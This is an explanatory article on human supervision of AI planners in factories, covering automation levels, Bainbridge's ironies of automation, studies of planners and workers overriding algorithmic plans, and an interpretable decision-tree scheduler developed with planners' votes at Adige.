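# Human-AI teamwork in factory planning and control: how people keep control of complex production

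## What an AI planner decides in a factory and what supervising it involves

Production planning and control is the work of deciding what a factory makes, when, on which machines and with which people. Software has done parts of this work since the 1960s. Early programs mostly did calculations, such as adding up the material an order needed or sorting jobs by due date, and a person made the decisions. An AI planner proposes decisions or makes them itself, using optimisation, machine learning or a language model. People set its goals, watch it and step in when needed, a role engineers call supervisory control. The planning manager is still accountable if an order ships late.

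### One order, from the monthly plan to the machine

A medium-sized machining plant might receive an order for 400 cast-iron pump housings, due in six weeks. Sales and production staff first decide whether the plant can take the order. They do this in the monthly plan, which covers the next several months and compares expected orders with the available hours of machines and people. They usually work in the company's enterprise software or in a spreadsheet.

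Material planning comes next, on a scale of weeks. The software breaks each housing down into a casting, bolts and a seal, subtracts the stock on hand and counts back from the delivery date. If the foundry needs three weeks to deliver castings, machining takes one week, and painting and assembly take another, the plant has one week to spare and must send the purchase order within that week.

A schedule sets which job runs on which machine, in what order and when. It typically covers a few days to a couple of weeks, and planners recompute it daily or whenever something breaks. On the day, software called a manufacturing execution system releases the job to the milling machine, shows the operator the right drawing and records good parts and scrap, minute by minute. The level below is process control, where a controller in the machine corrects spindle speed and feed many times a second, too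 fast for anyone to approve each correction.

NIST, the American standards institute, describes such a hierarchy in general terms as one in which each unit receives goals from the level above, observes the situation below and plans at its own resolution of time and space. But a disturbance at one level can affect the others. The controller deals with a worn tool in seconds, but if the tool ruins forty castings, the scheduler has to find machine time for forty more and the buyer has to get them from the foundry.

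People need most help with the scheduling step. Ten jobs waiting for one machine can run in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. A computer that checks a million orders a second can check them all in under four seconds, but with twenty jobs it would need about 77,000 years. If ten jobs each visit five machines, and each machine may take them in its own order, there are roughly 6 × 10³² combinations. Some scheduling problems are easy despite the large number of possible orders. On a single machine, when all jobs are ready at the start and change-over times do not depend on the sequence, a planner can minimize the maximum delay by sorting the jobs by due date, which can be done by hand. Sorting no longer guarantees the best result when the change-over time depends on which job came before, as it does when each family of parts needs a different fixture. Scheduling software then searches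 for a good sequence, often without proving that no better one exists. When a spindle breaks or the castings arrive late, the software has to search again.

The model inside the software also leaves out changes in how fast people work. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on human-centred factories, reports that conventional models treat workers as resources with a fixed speed. Such a model assumes that a crew at the end of a hard night shift works as fast as a fresh one.

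### Production systems that sense, learn and plan

In a cognitive production system, machines or software sense the state of the plant, learn from it and plan, instead of only executing fixed instructions. The term comes from German production research of the late 2000s. *Artificial Cognition in Production Systems* (Bannat, Bautze et al., 2011; online July 2010) describes the idea at length under the name "Cognitive Factory". The paper calls it a recent research trend and takes the definition from earlier work.

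Bannat and colleagues started from the problem that schedules from conventional planning systems soon stop working on the shop floor, because machines fail and supplies run out. Full automation had suited mass production, but it could not cope with many product variants in small batches. Skilled people could, since they react to surprises, plan ahead and learn, but they make production expensive in high-wage countries. The researchers therefore wanted to build some of these abilities into the machines. They adopt a demanding list of requirements for a cognitive system: reasoning from stored knowledge, learning from experience, explaining itself, taking instructions, knowing its own capabilities and coping with surprise.

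While the plant runs, the software models the processes, machines and workpieces, continually updates these models from sensor data, and uses them to choose the next action and its settings. In the pump-housing plant, sensor data from the milling machine might show that castings from one foundry wear out tools faster than usual. The software would then shorten its estimate of tool life, and the planner would schedule the next tool change earlier.

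Few applications in manufacturing existed when Bannat and colleagues wrote, so their list is best read as a plan for future work. An optimiser that finds a good job sequence does the planning but may do nothing else on the list, such as explain its results. Bannat and colleagues also don't settle how to divide work between people and machines. They call the integration of human workers a matter of the highest priority, but they also expect machine settings to improve without human intervention.

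### Stages and degrees of automation

Researchers often use a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 to describe how much of a task a machine has taken over. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The degree of automation depends on both how many stages the machine covers and how much of each one it does.

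Suppose the spindle of milling machine 3 fails at 10:40 on a Tuesday, with the housings half finished and nine other jobs waiting. A person or an AI planner then has to produce a new schedule.

| Stage | Low degree | Middle degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | An operator sees the stopped spindle and phones the planner | The machine reports the stop and a fault code | The software collects machine, stock and staffing data continuously |
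| Analysis | The planner works out from a list and from memory which orders will be late | The software estimates the repair time and lists the orders at risk | The software also predicts the effect of each possible new schedule |
| Decision | The planner chooses a new sequence | The software proposes three sequences; the planner picks or changes one | The software chooses |
| Action | The planner types in the change and tells the operators | The software sends out the sequence after the planner approves it | The software releases the new job lists and notifies the planner |

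The middle column shows one of many possible mixtures. A plant could fully automate the sensing and analysis and leave the decision manual, or show the planner one proposal instead of three, which would change her job considerably.

*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* explains how Parasuraman and his co-authors meant designers to use the model. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for one stage and asks whether it would add to the person's workload, make them complacent, or reduce their awareness and skill. If these effects are too severe, the designer adjusts the level and checks again. The designer then considers reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision before repeating the procedure for the other stages. A poor job sequence may only delay a delivery, whereas a wrong machine setting can break a tool or hurt somebody, so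 the same plant may well use different levels for the two.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by an American expert committee, records the objection that such scales lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can change during operation, and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. The table above partly supports both positions. It shows who does what at 10:40, but it has no place for the fact that the customer would accept 200 housings now and 200 later. The planner learned this from a phone call, and the software doesn't have the information.

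When the level of automation changes during operation, either the system changes it (adaptive automation), for instance after detecting that the person is performing worse, or the person does (adaptable automation). The National Academies committee notes that people can anticipate and prepare for changes they make themselves, but that a busy operator may have no time to make them. On the morning of a breakdown, for example, a planner would most like to hand over some work but has the least time to reconfigure the software.

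### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system's decision takes effect only after a person approves or enters it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the breakdown example, the planner is in the loop in the middle column and on the loop in the right-hand column. Pereira and colleagues describe an industrial version of the first arrangement, in which the software puts complex data into context and recommends an action, and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute it.

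Whether a person can approve each decision before the AI acts often depends on how much time there is. A person can approve tomorrow's schedule but not every spindle correction. The National Academies committee accepts that an AI system may have to act by itself when there is too little time for a person to do so, and considers it especially important in those cases that the people watching can see how the system is working.

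Both terms describe a person's authority but indicate little about how much attention that person pays. A planner who confirms 150 sequence changes in a shift, spending two seconds on each click, is formally in the loop. A colleague who is only on the loop, but who walks through the plant every hour and knows which orders are tight, may well have more control over production. What European law counts as human oversight is a separate question.

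### Four terms for what happens to the supervisor

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A planner who has it sees that milling machine 3 has stopped, knows that the housings don't fit on any other machine, and expects the paint shop to run out of work on Thursday. A screen of red and green tiles shows her only that the machine has stopped.

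Automation complacency is checking an automatic system less than its actual reliability warrants. Nobody can check everything, so a planner who seldom recounts a stock figure that is almost always right is using her time sensibly. She becomes complacent if she stops comparing planned change-over times with real ones after the schedule has worked for months, and so misses that a new fixture has added twenty minutes to each change.

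Automation bias is following a system's advice without weighing evidence against it. For example, an inspector sees a crack in a casting but puts it with the good parts because the camera system rated it as good. Unlike the complacent planner, he looked, but he ignored what he saw.

The out-of-the-loop problem is slower or worse manual performance after a period in which automation did the work. For example, if the scheduling server fails, a planner who has not built a sequence by hand for a year might need all morning for something that used to take her forty minutes. The National Academies committee attributes the problem to poor monitoring and misplaced trust, weak feedback from the system, and the lower engagement of people who have little to do. Better displays address only the weak feedback, and the committee points out that transparency helps only once the person is paying attention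 to the system. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In a short paper, *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, examined why a capable machine would produce a less capable supervisor. She argues that designers consider operators unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which they may get little support.

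Most of the work left to people is watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator changes a setting with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Fine timing fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again. Something is also probably wrong with the process when the operator takes over, so the task requires more skill than usual.

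The operator's knowledge suffers in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also lose knowledge of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to a failing plant by an alarm has no time to do this and must decide on minimal information.

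Watching is hardly easier. Bainbridge wrote that people cannot stay visually attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so automatic alarms have to catch the rare fault. Somebody must then notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The most serious difficulty is that a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. He cannot verify the calculation as it happens. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate for making the decision. A planner has this problem when the computer gives her one of 3,628,800 possible sequences. She can see that job 7 will be late, but not whether another sequence would have served the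 plant better.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is not feasible. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than hide a fault until it is beyond control. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She doubted that written procedures were enough, since they cannot cover every case, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

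The paper reviews other people's studies and reasons from them, and reports no new experiment. Its examples come from process plants and flight decks, and one of the most telling is an anecdote about a plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless management was present. Some parts of the argument apply to a planning office better than others. Planners usually have minutes or hours, and Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so her point about timing and manual skill matters little there. The problems of losing knowledge and of being unable to check a calculation one could not have done seem to apply to planners as much as to operators.

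Bainbridge's remedies are also open to question. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take an irony, in her sense, to be a solution that makes the problem bigger. They apply this idea to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits work systems to people, and include training, procedures, design and automation among the approaches concerned. On that view, more training may not solve the problem Bainbridge described.

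### The "magic human"

A designer who leaves the difficult cases to a person assumes that the person will fix whatever the machine cannot. Trentesaux and Millot (2016) named this belief the myth of the "magic human" in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the “Magic Human”*. HUMANISM, a research project at the French university UPHF, lists the same belief among the design shortcomings it set out to limit. The project's diagram of the magic human shows perfect observations, decisions and actions.

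Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable. A specification can make that assumption and also treat the operator as infallible. It gives normal operation to the software because people make mistakes, but a line near the end reads "if no feasible schedule exists, the planner intervenes". The document does not specify how she learns of the failure, what she sees on the screen or how many minutes she has before the machines run out of work.

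Trentesaux and Millot propose starting from what people can and cannot do, then examining each level of the system (strategic, tactical, operational) and choosing a degree of automation that suits the situation. In their HUMANISM scheme, people at the tactical level allocate tasks and order corrective actions, while robots and "smart products" at the level below largely organise themselves. A "safety filter" helps the supervisor detect incidents. The scheme is still a design proposal, and how well it works depends on how well its designers understand human limits.

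### The machine as teammate

Some researchers go further and call the machine a teammate, a term that implies more requirements than "tool" or "automatic system". Bocklisch and Huchler (2023), in *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?*, cite a definition in which team members work together towards a common goal and depend on each other, and each partner's behaviour should be observable, predictable and directable. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of the field, adds shared mental models, meaning a common understanding of the task and of what each side will do. A scheduler that met these requirements would let the planner see what it was about to change, behave roughly as she expected after a breakdown, and accept an instruction to keep the pump housings first.

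Bocklisch and Huchler treat teaming as a design metaphor and ask which parts of it a factory can use. They screened 948 documents, read 16 in full and selected three groundwork papers, one of which supplied five criteria for teaming: complementarity, shared knowledge and goals, bounded autonomy, mutual trust, and benevolence. They consider the first two the most promising for industry and would increase the machine's autonomy only after those are in place. They judge mutual trust and benevolence not applicable to manufacturing, because a worker can come to trust a machine that complements her and behaves transparently, but an AI scheduler cannot trust her or wish her well.

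They think even shared knowledge has limits, because experts can put only part of what they know into words, and a model built from sensor data may represent something that means nothing to the person at the machine. They add that a machine can be welcome without resembling a colleague, noting that construction workers name their excavators because the machines do what the workers cannot.

Huchler and other colleagues had followed a project that took the opposite approach for three years, developing a robot to wire control cabinets. Its developers first imitated the way people do the wiring, which led them towards full automation and a system too complex to work well. They planned no productive role for the workers, who waited and repeatedly stepped in when the robot made mistakes, and the researchers observed that skills declined. After several attempts at correction, the project fell back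 on the idea of a "supertool" workplace, planned around the workers' manual and mental abilities. The expected savings were now to come from making the existing employees more productive rather than from replacing their labour. This was a single project, and Bocklisch and Huchler give no output figures for either version.

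## Production planners who set aside the system's plan

Material-planning software produces a list of proposed production orders, each with a quantity and a date. The planner can release a proposed order unchanged, or override it by creating her own. An override can keep a delivery on schedule when the planner has information the software lacks, but it can also spoil a good plan if she is only following a habit, and the order book doesn't show which of the two happened.

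### How far planners follow a material-planning system

Researchers had long argued that planning software was inadequate, but it was unclear how far planners disregarded it. Fransoo and Wiers (2008) set out to measure this in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*. MRP stands for material requirements planning.

The researchers chose a setting in which the system's model represented reality adequately. Planners have an obvious reason to ignore a system that contains the wrong machine speeds or recipes. With an adequate model, any neglect must have some other cause.

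Fransoo and Wiers collected planners' decisions and compared them with the system's proposals. *Spreadsheet Application still dominates Enterprise Resource Planning and Advanced Planning Systems* (de Man and Strandhagen, 2018), a later paper on planning practice, describes the comparison in terms of production orders, some proposed by the system and others created by hand. For example, if the software proposed 200 pump housings for Monday and the planner instead created an order for 120 on Wednesday, that would count as neglect.

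The planners neglected the recommendations systematically and to a large extent, and more so when the planning problem was more complex. This looks more like a separate way of planning, with the software's list as an input at most, than like planners trusting the software and correcting its occasional mistakes. But counting how often planners departed from the recommendations doesn't show whether the plant did better or worse as a result.

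### Why complexity brought more neglect

*Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on planners and their software, reports that Fransoo and Wiers mainly attribute planners' decisions to set aside the system's plan to missing information, particularly in complex tasks. This is probably compatible with the choice of a setting with an adequate model, because a model can have the right processing times and capacities and still contain nothing about a truck that broke down that morning. When more products and machines depend on one another, a single missing fact can disrupt more orders.

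De Man and Strandhagen write that company software can provide an initial plan but often doesn't help the planner analyse and update it. They describe three cases in which planners relied on spreadsheets for capacity planning and scheduling. If they are right, a planner with a hard problem may leave the system even when its plan is good, because the software doesn't let her try out changes.

Planners may also set aside the system's plan because they fall back on routine when a problem gets too hard for them. Behavioural research had found that decision makers do this as complexity and workload rise, whereas control theory suggests that harder problems need a greater variety of responses. *Action variety of planners* (2005), a working paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, tested both predictions with planning data from a chemical plant. The plant had only one work centre, so it was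 simple enough to measure the main effect. When tasks became more complex and there was no time pressure, the planners used a greater variety of actions. This is some evidence against the routine explanation, but it comes from one simple plant, and greater variety does not mean that the actions were good.

If missing information is the main cause, one remedy is for planners to change the system's parameters instead of its final plan. Fransoo and Wiers propose this, according to Azani and colleagues, provided that planners get the feedback they need to do so. A planner who hears that castings will take four weeks instead of three would enter four weeks and let the software recompute every order that uses them.

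Parameter changes can do damage too. The same review describes a laboratory experiment by Haeussler and others on what they call a lead-time updating trap. Suppliers kept updating their lead times to protect themselves against penalties and late deliveries. This set off a chain reaction of overproduction, excess stock and further human intervention. Something similar may happen in real plants. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* summarises a study, co-authored by Fransoo, of the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves. The company's planners worked hard at rescheduling open orders and updating lead times, yet on-time delivery at first stayed low. Each correction may have been sensible on its own, but every planner downstream then had to react to it.

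All of these findings come from a small body of research. Azani and colleagues' database search returned 59,404 articles on production planning, of which 856 discussed the role of people. After screening those 856 and following up citations, they had 24 relevant papers.

### Bakers who overrule the forecast

Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) studied whether people overrule algorithms out of unconscious bias, as some studies suggest, or for reasons that come from the situation. Their short paper for the information-systems conference ICIS, *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analyses almost a million forecasting decisions from a bakery chain in Central Europe, together with interviews. A bakery has to decide every day how much of each product to make, so it provides far more decisions to examine than a plant with a few large orders.

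They found that the craft workers overruled the forecasts deliberately. The workers used information from the situation and from their own senses that the AI system would otherwise have left out. For instance, a baker might notice that the dough is rising slowly on a cold morning. The workers also had motives that conflict with economic efficiency but are central to their craft.

These findings explain why the bakers overrule the software, but they don't establish that the bakers forecast better. Testing that would require comparing sales, leftovers and empty shelves after accepted and overruled forecasts. Even this comparison could mislead if a baker makes too much of a slow-selling rye loaf because she thinks a proper bakery should have it. Her decision counts as an error by the software's measure, but management has to decide whether the chain should regard it as one, and more sales data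 won't settle that.

Heavier industry can also rely on people's knowledge of the situation. Rouncefield, of Lancaster University's computing department, reports on the control room of a plant that makes diesel engines to individual specification. The plant used various automation systems, but production still depended on staff who dealt resourcefully with whatever came up. The study closely observes one plant and shows how planning gets done there, but it does not estimate the value of any single decision.

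### Packing instructions that allow for the packer

Warehouse packing offers better evidence on how deviations affect working time, because a computer can time each package. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm prescribed which items to put in which box and in what order, so as to fill the box as fully as possible. Workers deviated for 5.8% of packages. Imdahl (2023) adds, in the lecture slides *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, that roughly three quarters of these deviations were switches to a larger box, and that packing time rose by half.

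Sun and colleagues attribute the deviations to two mechanisms. Sometimes the worker has information the algorithm lacks and therefore a better solution. For example, an item may be fragile or awkwardly shaped in a way that its listed dimensions do not show. In other cases, the worker can't follow a complicated instruction exactly or doesn't want to. A plan that fills 97% of a box may take several attempts to pack, so a worker with a queue of parcels uses a bigger one.

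The researchers then adapted the algorithm to the workers. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised field experiment, Alibaba assigned orders to either the new algorithm or the original one. Workers switched 29.5% of the targeted packages to a larger box under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the new one, and average packing time for these packages was 4.5% lower under the new algorithm. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from the business school where Zhang works, puts the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

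The gain is moderate, since workers still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages. The revised algorithm probably also uses more cardboard. Under the original algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about seven in ten of the targeted packages, and some of these presumably now ship in a larger one.

The new algorithm works without information on why a worker would switch boxes. This is convenient in packing, where the worst outcome is a slightly oversized box, but a scheduler built on the same principle would be riskier. If a foreman always puts one customer's jobs first out of habit, an algorithm trained to anticipate his changes would do the same. The habit would then disappear from the override statistics but still delay other customers' jobs.

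### Three jobs and a suspicion

A small example shows when overriding the system's plan helps. One machine has three jobs waiting. Job A takes 4 hours and is due at hour 9, job B takes 2 hours and is due at hour 3, and job C takes 3 hours and is due at hour 5. The system proposes the order B, C, A, which finishes every job on time. The foreman suspects that the material for B won't arrive until hour 2, and considers running C first.

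| Order | B's material is there at the start | B's material arrives at hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A (proposed) | B ends at 2, C at 5, A at 9: no lateness | B ends at 4, C at 7, A at 11: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours late |
| C, B, A (override) | C ends at 3, B at 5, A at 9: 2 hours late | The same finishing times: 2 hours late |

The override causes 2 hours of lateness whether or not the material is late, because B does not start until hour 3. If *p* is the chance that the material is late, the proposed order causes 5*p* hours of lateness on average. Overriding therefore reduces average lateness only if 5*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* is above 40%.

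Phoning the supplier would be better still. Suppose the chance of late material is exactly 40%, so both orders lose 2 hours on average. If the foreman can find out before the start whether the material will be late, he can keep the proposed order when the material will be on time and switch when it won't, which reduces the average loss to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 hours.

The foreman could also follow the advice to change a parameter and enter hour 2 as the earliest start for B. Of the six possible orders, C, B, A then has the least total lateness, so a scheduler that minimises lateness would propose it by itself. But such a field usually accepts only a single time, so the foreman cannot enter a probability. A foreman who thinks there is a 25% chance of late material and enters hour 2 gets the wrong order, because at 25% the original proposal averages only 1.25 hours of lateness.

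Suppose two foremen each change the sequence B, C, A to C, B, A on twenty occasions. The first does it only when the supplier's driver has called to warn of a delay, and the material is late in 80% of his cases. The system's sequence would have caused 16 × 5 = 80 hours of lateness, and his caused 40. The second has put C first ever since the software got a job wrong last spring. The material is late in only 10% of his cases, so the system's sequence would have caused 2 × 5 = 10 hours of lateness, while his also caused 40.

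A manager who looks at single days could easily misjudge both foremen. On four of the twenty days, the well-informed foreman delays job B without any benefit. On two days the other foreman saves three hours, and he may well cite those days when someone questions his method.

The 40% also depends on treating every late hour as equally bad. If B's customer minds delays less, so that an hour's delay on B matters half as much as one on A or C, the loss from the override falls from 2 to 1, and the loss from the proposed order with late material falls from 5 to 4.5. The break-even chance drops to about 22%. Like the bakers, a foreman may override the software because he values the result differently, even when he accepts every fact it uses.

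### Habit, distrust and self-protection

Local knowledge can justify an override, but people also override for other reasons. A field experiment on automatic reordering in shops, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), found that store managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended ordering, and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The study links this behaviour to behavioural biases. A manager with a real reason would sometimes order early and sometimes late, depending on the item, so a constant tendency to do the opposite of the recommendation is reason to suspect bias.

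Azani and colleagues draw on forecasting research, which has found that people often reject an algorithm's predictions in favour of their own judgement even when the predictions are accurate enough. This aversion grows after they receive bad advice. One remedy designers have tried is to explain the system's proposal. The opposite error, accepting a proposal that should be overridden, does not appear in the override log.

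People also override the system to protect themselves. Azani and colleagues distinguish unintentional biases from intentional ones, which can arise when a person's incentives differ from the company's. Amazon's warehouse managers may be an example. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which relays a Business Insider report, managers repeatedly overrode software that recommended staffing levels, particularly when they feared that understaffing would hurt their own area's productivity. Some found loopholes to add staff hours.

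The managers gave a different account. *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software*, an article by Drecksler in an e-commerce newsletter, reports their complaint that the software misses what is happening on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns. It also reports that Amazon had concluded that recommendations alone would not change behaviour, and that its roadmaps made hard enforcement a goal for 2026. Amazon said that the story's premise was wrong, that it was piloting the tools at a few American sites to inform managers' judgement, not replace it, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. Both accounts of the overrides could be true of the same manager on the same day, and enforcement would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones.

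### Records that separate good overrides from bad ones

To tell the two foremen apart, a factory needs more than a count of overrides. In the three-job example it would need the following.

| Record | Entry in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the data behind it | B, C, A; material for B expected at the start | Shows whether the software lacked a fact |
| The override and its time | C, B, A, entered before the machine starts | Shows that the decision came before the outcome |
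| The reason, written down at once | "B's material probably not here until hour 2" | Gives a claim that somebody can check |
| What happened | Material arrived at hour 2; jobs ended at hours 3, 5 and 9 | Shows whether the suspicion was right |
| Cases without an override | Arrival times on days when the foreman accepted the plan | Shows how often the material is late when he suspects nothing |

The last row is needed for comparison, although factories may be tempted to leave it out because nothing unusual happened on those days. If the material is late just as often when the foreman accepts the plan as when he overrides it, his suspicion does not help predict late material. An analyst can also use these records to replay the rejected plan with the real arrival times and compare the resulting lateness with what actually happened. This takes a minute for one machine, but for a whole plant the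 replay is an estimate, because other people would also have reacted to the rejected plan.

Asking for reasons also changes behaviour. Azani and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodwin in which forecasters had to enter a reason for each change they made to a statistical forecast. This increased their use of the system's suggestions, as did asking whether they wanted to make a change, with "no" as the default. Requiring a reason may usefully discourage habitual overrides, but it may also discourage those based on knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as a baker's feel for the dough. A factory should therefore treat an empty or clumsy reason as only weak evidence of habit, and judge overrides by their outcomes over many cases.

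With enough cases, software can help tell useful interventions from harmful ones. *Human-machine interaction in order decisions*, a study of about 180,000 orders at a manufacturer of material-handling equipment, links planners' deviations to item characteristics such as variable demand, lead time and uncertain supply. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments on pricing in online retail, with around 700,000 products. They found that some human interventions helped the company and others harmed it, and that algorithms could predict which ones would help.

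Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, applied the idea to purchasing. They trained models on four years of orders from a large maker of materials-handling equipment to predict when a planner would improve on the system's recommendation, so that the company could automate the rest. In their setting, the method automates around 84% of recommendations and keeps three times as many of the planners' improvements as automating at random.

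Imdahl's slides on an earlier version show why this is attractive. Planners adjusted only 3.5% of recommendations, although they might have to review every one. With more than 70% of orders automated, they adjusted 5.9% of the orders that the model had picked out for human attention, and only 47% of those adjustments were improvements.

In the slides, the threshold depends on the gain from an improvement (*g*), the loss from a change that does not help (*s*) and the value of the planner's time (*c*). An order is worth sending to the planner if the chance of an improvement exceeds (*s* + *c*) / (*g* + *s*). In the three-job example, the override gains 3 hours if the material is late and loses 2 if it is not. If the foreman's time is given no value, the threshold is 2/5, the same 40% as before. If his time is valued the same as half an hour of lateness, the threshold rises to 50%.

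When the software handles an order by itself, nobody learns what the planner would have done, so the model has less data to learn from when conditions change. Imdahl and colleagues therefore account for the value of learning when they set the threshold, and report that their models kept their predictive performance over time despite substantial shifts in the data. Accounting for learning can mean sending the planner some orders she is unlikely to improve, so that the company can still find out which orders she would improve.

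## Schedulers that planners can read and adjust

Planners override a schedule when they have information the software lacks, but they may also do it because they can't see why the software puts job 7 before job 3. Some researchers have tried to solve the second problem with schedulers whose rules a planner can read and influence.

### The scheduling project at Adige

Adige, an Italian company in the BLM Group, builds laser tube-cutting machines. It buys more than half of its components from suppliers and tries to deliver within three weeks, so a late component quickly disrupts the schedule. Its planners do most of the scheduling themselves and revise the schedule every week. In *An intelligent Digital Twin based on machine learning for interpretable decision-making*, Genetti, Scarton and colleagues describe a six-month project in which University of Trento researchers developed a scheduler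 with the company's managers and planning office.

In the first round, the researchers tried five standard methods, including a genetic algorithm and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The results looked promising in simulation, but the planners and the operations director kept making remarks such as "I'd like to know why the system proposes". They were reluctant to use software they couldn't understand or debug. For the second round, the researchers restricted the software to rules written as decision trees.

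### From a simulated shop to a decision tree

The scheduler tries out rules on a digital twin, a computer model that takes its starting data from the real system, to avoid disturbing the real plant. The twin covers a simplified part of Adige's supply chain, with twelve machine types, twenty assembly areas, three kinds of specialist workers and two purchased components, c1 and c2.

When an assembly area becomes free, the twin assigns it to the waiting order with the highest priority, and the order stays there until the machine is complete. At the start of each simulated day, the twin checks the orders from highest to lowest priority. Work on an order goes ahead only if the components for its next stage have arrived and enough workers are free. Some quantities, such as transport times, vary at random. At the end of the run, the twin reports the makespan, the time until the last order is complete.

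A decision tree sets the priorities. It can use five facts about an order: the machine type, the arrival dates of c1 and c2, the delivery date and the number of orders still to process. The tree below has the shape that most published descriptions give for the best tree on Adige's own orders, but its dates and priorities are illustrative (10 is the most urgent).

```
Delivery due before day 60?
  no  -> priority 3
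  yes -> Component c1 arrives before day 10?
           yes -> priority 10
           no  -> Machine type m1?
                    no  -> priority 6
                    yes -> Delivery due before day 40?
                             yes -> priority 5
                             no  -> priority 3
```

For an m1 machine due on day 45 whose c1 arrives on day 12, the answers are yes, no, yes and no, which gives it priority 3. An m5 machine with the same c1 date gets priority 6 even if it is due ten days later. A planner can find this oddity in a minute and ask whether there is a good reason for it, which she could not do with only a list of start dates.

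The software generates these trees automatically, starting with twenty random ones. Each is stored as a list of 100 whole numbers that a fixed grammar translates into questions and priorities. The software tests every tree in five simulated runs and shuffles the orders each time, so that a tree can't succeed merely because it suits one sequence. During these runs, reinforcement learning also adjusts the priorities at the ends of the branches, favouring those that led to a short makespan. Each adjustment keeps 99.9% of the old value, so a single lucky run changes little.

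The software then breeds new trees. To choose each parent, it draws two trees at random and keeps the better one. It then swaps sections of the parents' number lists and replaces some numbers at random. It carries the better trees into the next generation and runs for 100 generations. Genetti and colleagues ran it on an ordinary laptop.

### The tree in words and the planner's vote

At first, staff had trouble even with a readable tree. They had to translate abbreviations such as "dd" for delivery date, and for some branches they couldn't justify the result or disagreed about what it meant. So the researchers had four language models describe each tree in plain words. The prompt explains the scheduling problem, gives the tree in a form resembling program code and includes a sample description. It also tells the model to mention every feature the tree uses and to avoid jargon and numbers.

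The published descriptions show that this step can introduce errors. In GPT-4o's description, the best tree gives an order with an early delivery date top priority if c1 arrives early, and otherwise checks the machine type. The description from Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model, reverses these two branches. At least one description must be wrong, and those from the other two models match GPT-4o's. A planner can resolve the conflict by reading the tree, but the descriptions are meant to make that unnecessary.

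"Relatively close" is easier to read than "before day 40", but the planner can't use it to work out where a particular order will end up. The models also add reasons that aren't in the tree. The text from Mistral's model gives ample time as the reason for the low priority, but the software chose the tree because it produced a short makespan, which doesn't guarantee that each customer gets the machine on time.

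Planners influence the search by voting. Every ten generations, a web page shows the two best trees with their descriptions, and the planner picks the one she prefers. Her vote raises that tree's score, so the software is more likely to use it as a parent, and later trees tend to resemble it. A planner who dislikes the branch for m1 machines can vote for a tree without it if the page shows one. She can't delete the branch or change day 40 to day 45. Genetti and colleagues list such editing as future work.

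### What the Adige tests measured

The researchers compared the scheduler with an otherwise identical version without votes. They ran each version ten times on five sets of orders. Four sets were synthetic, with 100 orders each, and the fifth contained 345 real orders from 2021 to 2024. The two versions performed about equally well. With votes, the search needed up to 21% fewer simulations to reach the same makespan, and it ended with a shorter makespan on three of the five sets, including the real one. The gain in speed was statistically significant on only two sets, and on the real orders it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.069).

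Running fewer simulations saves computing time, but that matters little to a company that reschedules every week or two. The claim that readable trees perform as well as opaque methods is more interesting. Genetti and colleagues say the version without votes matched, and sometimes beat, the genetic algorithm, reinforcement learning and two other optimisers, but they base this on their own earlier work, which was still under review. They don't compare any version with the schedules Adige's planners made, so the results don't show whether the company would deliver sooner.

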